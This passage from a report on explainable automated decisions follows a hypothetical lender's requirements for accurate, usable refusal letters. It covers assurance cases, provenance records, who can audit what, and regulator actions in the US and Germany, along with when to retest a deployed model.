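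A drop in appeals is good only if the people who gave them up had no case. The announced results don't show whether that was true, because they don't separate correct rulings from mistaken ones. But the general explanation of how the AI worked contained nothing about the participant's own case, and it still achieved 0.80 of the specific explanation's 0.93-point reduction. Most of the effect therefore probably didn't come from people checking the reasons for their ruling and finding them sound. Some may have reasonably concluded that the AI was usually reliable. Others may simply have felt better treated, which has some value to people in court but doesn't help them decide whether to appeal.

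The participants were also imagining the ruling and had no money or freedom at stake. Even with an explanation, their average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

The total number of appeals can't show whether an explanation works. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court and 100 of the rulings are mistaken:

| Explanation | Appeals against the 100 mistaken rulings | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | All appeals |
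| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| One that helps people find errors | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| One that only reassures them | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Both explanations halve the number of appeals, and a busy court would welcome either. But the reassuring one leaves 70 mistaken rulings unchallenged, compared with 10 for the helpful one. Courts may not find out which kind of explanation they have. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found that evaluations covered efficiency well but did too little to assess fairness and whether people understood.

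To fill in such a table, a court would need independent judges to re-examine a sample of rulings, including ones that nobody appealed. The lender's task is easier because, in the test for L2, it already knows which mock letters contain a wrong figure. It only has to count how many people in each group would challenge the refusal.

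## Showing that a deployed system meets its requirements

The lender has a separate test for each of its five requirements, L1 to L5, but it could pass all five and still run a system in which too few people catch mistakes. Suppose 80% of the participants in L2's test spot the wrong figure in their letter. The testers hand them the letter, but if one in ten refused applicants never opens theirs, only 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the people with a wrong figure will notice it. None of the five tests covers unopened letters, so someone has to work out what the tests show together and what they miss.

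### Arguing for a whole system

To show that a system has a required property in its setting, safety engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They state a main claim and divide it into smaller ones until a test result or document can support each one directly. A reader can then see which claims have good evidence and which have none.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable outline. Its main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support it:

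- **Right method.** The explanation gives the type of information the user needs and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context.** It reaches the right people, at the right time, in the place where they need it.
- **Right format.** Those people can understand it in the form they receive.

Before filling in the outline, a team has to ask why its project needs interpretability. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) suggests that this step might allow the pattern to support wider ethical claims too. The lender's reason is that applicants should be able to get mistakes corrected, so its case has to show more than that they understand the letter.

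Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Nobody can follow how either network reaches its output. But clinicians also identify the tissues before they diagnose, so they can inspect the map and judge whether the diagnosis fits it. Ward and Habli consider this explanation clearly faithful, because the system uses the map to reach its diagnosis.

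Ward and Habli are right about that step, but a clinician who sees a correct map and a wrong diagnosis can't find out what went wrong inside the second network. They cite the map and the system's structure as evidence, but no test of whether clinicians notice a faulty map. A completed diagram can therefore look more convincing than its evidence warrants. Ward and Habli say that practitioners still need to evaluate the pattern.

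An interpretable system can be unsafe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods can contribute to a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

### A case for the loan letter

The lender's main claim could be that an applicant refused because of a wrong figure can discover the error and get the decision corrected. The case for this claim applies to the current model, the current letter, and employed applicants who can read the letter's language.

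| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The letter contains the right information | Interviews with refused applicants, and mock letters with planted errors | Other applicants may need different information |
| Its figures are the ones the model used | L1: no mismatch in 200 test refusals | Rare mismatches |
| It reaches the right person in time | Posting dates and returned mail | Whether she opens it, and whether she has already taken a dearer loan |
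| She can use it at home | L2: 87 of 100 participants found the wrong figure | Whether she will look for her own papers |
| The lender corrects the decision | L5: correct results in all 60 mock challenges | Whether staff treat real challenges the same way |

The last claim goes beyond Ward and Habli's pattern. L4 would need a separate case, because loan officers have a different task.

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If 1.5% of all letters contained a mismatch, a random sample of 200 would include none about 5% of the time (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year would send 150 mismatched letters at that 1.5% rate.

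The evidence is weakest on what applicants do at home. L2's testers give participants the payslips and bank statements, whereas a real applicant has to find her own soon after being refused. The lender can't ethically plant errors in real letters, but it could telephone a random sample of refused applicants two weeks after the refusal and ask whether they checked the figures. If 60% had checked, and they were as good at finding errors as the test participants, about 0.6 × 87% = 52% of applicants with a wrong figure would find it. That result would be a better reason to redesign the letter than the result of another test of L1.

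People who write a case for their own system tend to look for evidence in its favour, so the lender should ask someone else to look for flaws in the argument, starting with the right-hand column.

### Rebuilding a model from its record

Several of these claims depend on the lender's records. To meet L5, for instance, the lender has to rerun the version of the model that refused the applicant. Provenance is the record of where a model's data, settings and versions came from. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) use provenance to verify interpretability itself.

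They start from the problem that nobody can measure interpretability directly, and break the requirement down in steps:

1. The development process shall include interpretations of predictions for the user.
2. To ensure this, developers shall be able to trace everything the process produces.
3. To make tracing possible, the process shall save provenance.
4. It shall therefore save the training data, the test data, the preprocessing steps and the model's formula.

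A tester can check the last step by looking at the items the process has saved. Vonderhaar and colleagues reason that if these items are there, the top-level requirement is also met.

They tested this on a simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data with one input. Working from the saved record in Microsoft Excel, they removed the empty data points, rescaled the input as the original program had, and had Excel calculate the line, which matched the original formula.

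Their other test used a model that takes inputs such as age, education and weekly working hours and predicts whether someone has a high income. They couldn't reproduce its behaviour in a spreadsheet, so they saved the selected inputs and a set of counterfactual explanations instead of a formula. They then drew a diagram of how counterfactuals could map the model's behaviour, with the input combinations that lead to a high-income prediction inside a sphere and the others outside.

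The paper concludes that the method "successfully verifies" interpretability for both models. The regression test shows that a person with the record and some statistical skill can reconstruct the formula, which is valuable because the Houston teachers' expert couldn't even recompute their scores. But only the top requirement mentions a user, and no user took part in either test. Even if the lender saved every item on the list, an applicant who can't read the formula would understand no more than before.

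Vonderhaar and colleagues define interpretability as insight into the patterns in the data, which is closer to what a record can provide. But someone still has to gain that insight, and the tests establish only that the information needed for it exists.

The counterfactual test is even weaker. Saved counterfactuals could be wrong, and a tester could check them only by running the model, which the test's requirements don't include saving. A tester also learns little from a few counterfactuals about the regions between them, which may not be as regular as a sphere.

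The team found no existing tool that could record everything properly. The one they chose stored the preprocessing steps as if they were model parameters. Preprocessing can change a result as much as the model does. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 euros a year before tax and 30,000 after it, and repays 1,500 euros a month. Her debt ratio is 45% if calculated from income before tax and 60% if calculated from income after tax. An auditor who finds only "45%" in the record can't tell whether the lender's program used the same measure of income for every applicant.

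A record of how developers built the model is also not enough to reconstruct a refusal. For that, the lender needs a record of each decision:

> L6. For four years after each decision, the lender shall keep the applicant's figures before and after preprocessing, the preprocessing steps, the model version, the threshold, the score and the letter. *Acceptance criterion:* An auditor picks 100 past decisions at random. Someone who did not build the system recomputes every score and decision from the stored record and model, and all of them match.

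L6 strengthens the claim that the letter's figures are the ones the model used, but the lender must then protect several years of financial data about people it turned away.

### Who can check what

No single party can check the whole case. Each has different access and different reasons to overlook a problem:

| Who | What they can check best | Access they need | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
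| Developer | Whether explanations are faithful to the model | The model, code and training data | Checks its own work and rarely meets applicants |
| Deployer | Whether letters are accurate and people can use them | Decision records, the version in use, and applicants | May not see inside a model it has bought |
| Outside auditor | Whether the tests were fair and the results reproducible | The records, and permission to run the model on invented cases | The deployer usually chooses and pays the auditor |
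| Regulator | Whether a problem recurs across complaints or companies | Legal power to demand records, and staff who can analyse them | Can examine only a few systems closely |
| Affected person | Whether the facts about her are right | Her recorded figures, and someone who must answer her | Sees only her own case |

An applicant who is refused credit has the least access to the system, but she may notice an error that an auditor would miss. If a clerk mistyped her debt ratio, the auditor could recompute her score perfectly from the recorded data and never discover the mistake.

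Banking supervisors mostly focus on whether a bank understands its own models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviewed guidelines from five countries. The guidelines require validation by people who didn't develop the model, but they don't explicitly cover a bank's responsibilities to the customers the model affects. A lender could therefore satisfy its banking supervisor without showing a letter to an applicant.

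### When someone else holds the evidence

In November 2026, Jankov and Piernot pointed out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence. A lender may buy its model from a company that built it on a second company's model and runs it on a third's computers. The lender's software often logs what it sent and what came back, but not the model version, the settings or the threshold. If the log for a refused applicant contains only the applicant's figures and a score of 0.45, nobody can tell whether the threshold that day was 0.5, which would explain the refusal, or 0.4, which would make it an error. The supplier may also have replaced the model, in which case the lender can't meet L5.

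Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The guidelines Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed differ on what a bank should do in this position. The American guidelines let it rely more on testing the model from the outside, such as by changing an input and watching the output. The Japanese ones accept validation with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bank must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.

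Outside tests would be enough for L3, because the lender can submit the same application with different debt ratios. But these tests can't recover the version of the model that refused someone last spring, so the lender should make L5 and L6 conditions of the purchase, and not use the model for refusals if the supplier won't agree. "Fully understand" is a harder condition to apply, since even the developers of a large neural network might not meet it.

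Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow a complex model that falls slightly short of explainability standards if it performs clearly better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests and an automatic shutdown in extreme situations. This seems reasonable for risks that the bank bears. But these safeguards do little for a refused applicant, because even a stable model will refuse her every time it receives the wrong debt ratio.

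### What regulators found

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes reviews of car-loan companies whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The companies had not validated that their methods for choosing the reasons in refusal notices produced accurate results. Examiners told them to test those methods. The companies then revised their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. The Bureau published no error rate, so the public can't tell how many applicants received a wrong reason.

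When the Bureau withdrew its guidance on such notices that May, it did not question the content, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* from July 2025 illustrates how a lender can fail to give accurate, specific reasons for refusing an application. The student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle several allegations, including discrimination, all of which it denies. The Attorney General alleged that employees who refused an application had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors the company's models used, so they picked something else. The Attorney General also alleged that when the company introduced a model to generate reasons automatically, it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why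 the application had failed, with no insight into the lending model's decision.

The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest's policy required written certification that new lending criteria were fair, but that its compliance officer never received a certificate. An assurance case that cited the policy as evidence would have looked complete. The settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its models, store the inputs and predictions for each application, and retain documentation of its automated decisions for four years, the period used in L6.

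In Hamburg, the review followed complaints from applicants with good credit records. A financial company had automatically refused them credit cards and given them answers too general to follow. The city's data protection authority announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined the company 492,000 euros. According to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the company worked with the authority on new wording that would make refusals understandable while protecting legitimate secrets. The authority substantially reduced the fine because of this cooperation.

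A court can also overrule a regulator that accepts an inadequate explanation. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 a court in Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained a score of 85.96%, and required the data protection authority to enforce a fuller explanation.

The American examiners checked whether the reasons were accurate, and the Hamburg authority checked whether people could follow them. Neither describes a test in which a sample of applicants read the notices and tried to use them. The published evidence for the Hamburg wording is the authority's judgement, though the wording may be much better than what it replaced.

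The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor*, with partners in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia, is developing a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' models more directly, using their own tools. The project was still in progress in August 2025.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system that the testers examined, and deployed systems change. *E-LENS* (2025) therefore calls for continuous updates to an assurance case as data and performance change. Deciding what counts as a change is harder. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some guidelines prescribe a procedure for model changes without making clear what a change is for an AI model, which may update automatically as new data arrive. The lender can avoid arguments later by listing the events in advance:

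| Event | Test again | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining with the same inputs | L3, L4, L5, L6 | The values in the letter and the quality of the advice may change, and the lender must keep the old version |
| A new input, such as savings | L1 to L6 | The letter, the records and the papers that applicants need all change |
| A different threshold | L3, L4, L5, L6 | The same score can now lead to a different decision |
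| A redesigned or translated letter | L1, L2 | A figure may be missing or easier to overlook |
| Lending to self-employed people | L2, L4 | They have no payslips, and "years in job" means something different |

Nothing about the model or the letter has to change for the last of these to matter.

The Massachusetts settlement uses a similar list of "trigger events" for repeating discrimination tests. Its examples include a model update, new regulatory guidance and credible complaints from employees. Complaints from applicants aren't among them, although such complaints exposed the problem in Hamburg.

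A supplier may change its model without telling the lender. To detect this, the lender can submit the same invented applicants every week and compare the scores. The refused applicant's figures, for instance, should always give 0.45. Four suitably chosen applicants are enough to reveal any change to the loan formula, but a neural network's scores for other people could change while its scores for the test applicants stay the same.

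Complaints and reversed decisions are useful signals, but their totals are as ambiguous as the number of court appeals. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 200 of them have a wrong figure in their letter, and 80 of those complain. The next year, only 40 complain. The clerks may have made half as many mistakes, or applicants may have missed more of them. The lender's yearly comparison of refusals with applicants' documents can show which happened if the sample is large enough. In a random sample of 1,000 files, about 10 with mistakes would suggest that mistakes had halved and that 40% of the people affected still complained. About 20 would suggest that mistakes were as common as before and only 20% complained, so the lender should repeat L2. A sample of 100 files would be too small, because the lender would expect one wrong file in the first case and two in the second.

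The lender should also record why it reversed each decision. If typing errors cluster at one branch, that branch needs better data entry. The lender has reason to examine the new version if reversals rise just after an update.

If a repeated test fails, the lender has to deal with the letters it has already sent. Suppose L1 passed in April and fails in October. Everyone refused in between, about 5,000 people, may have received the wrong figures. The lender would have to check their records and write to those affected. With monthly tests, it would have to check about 830 people's records.
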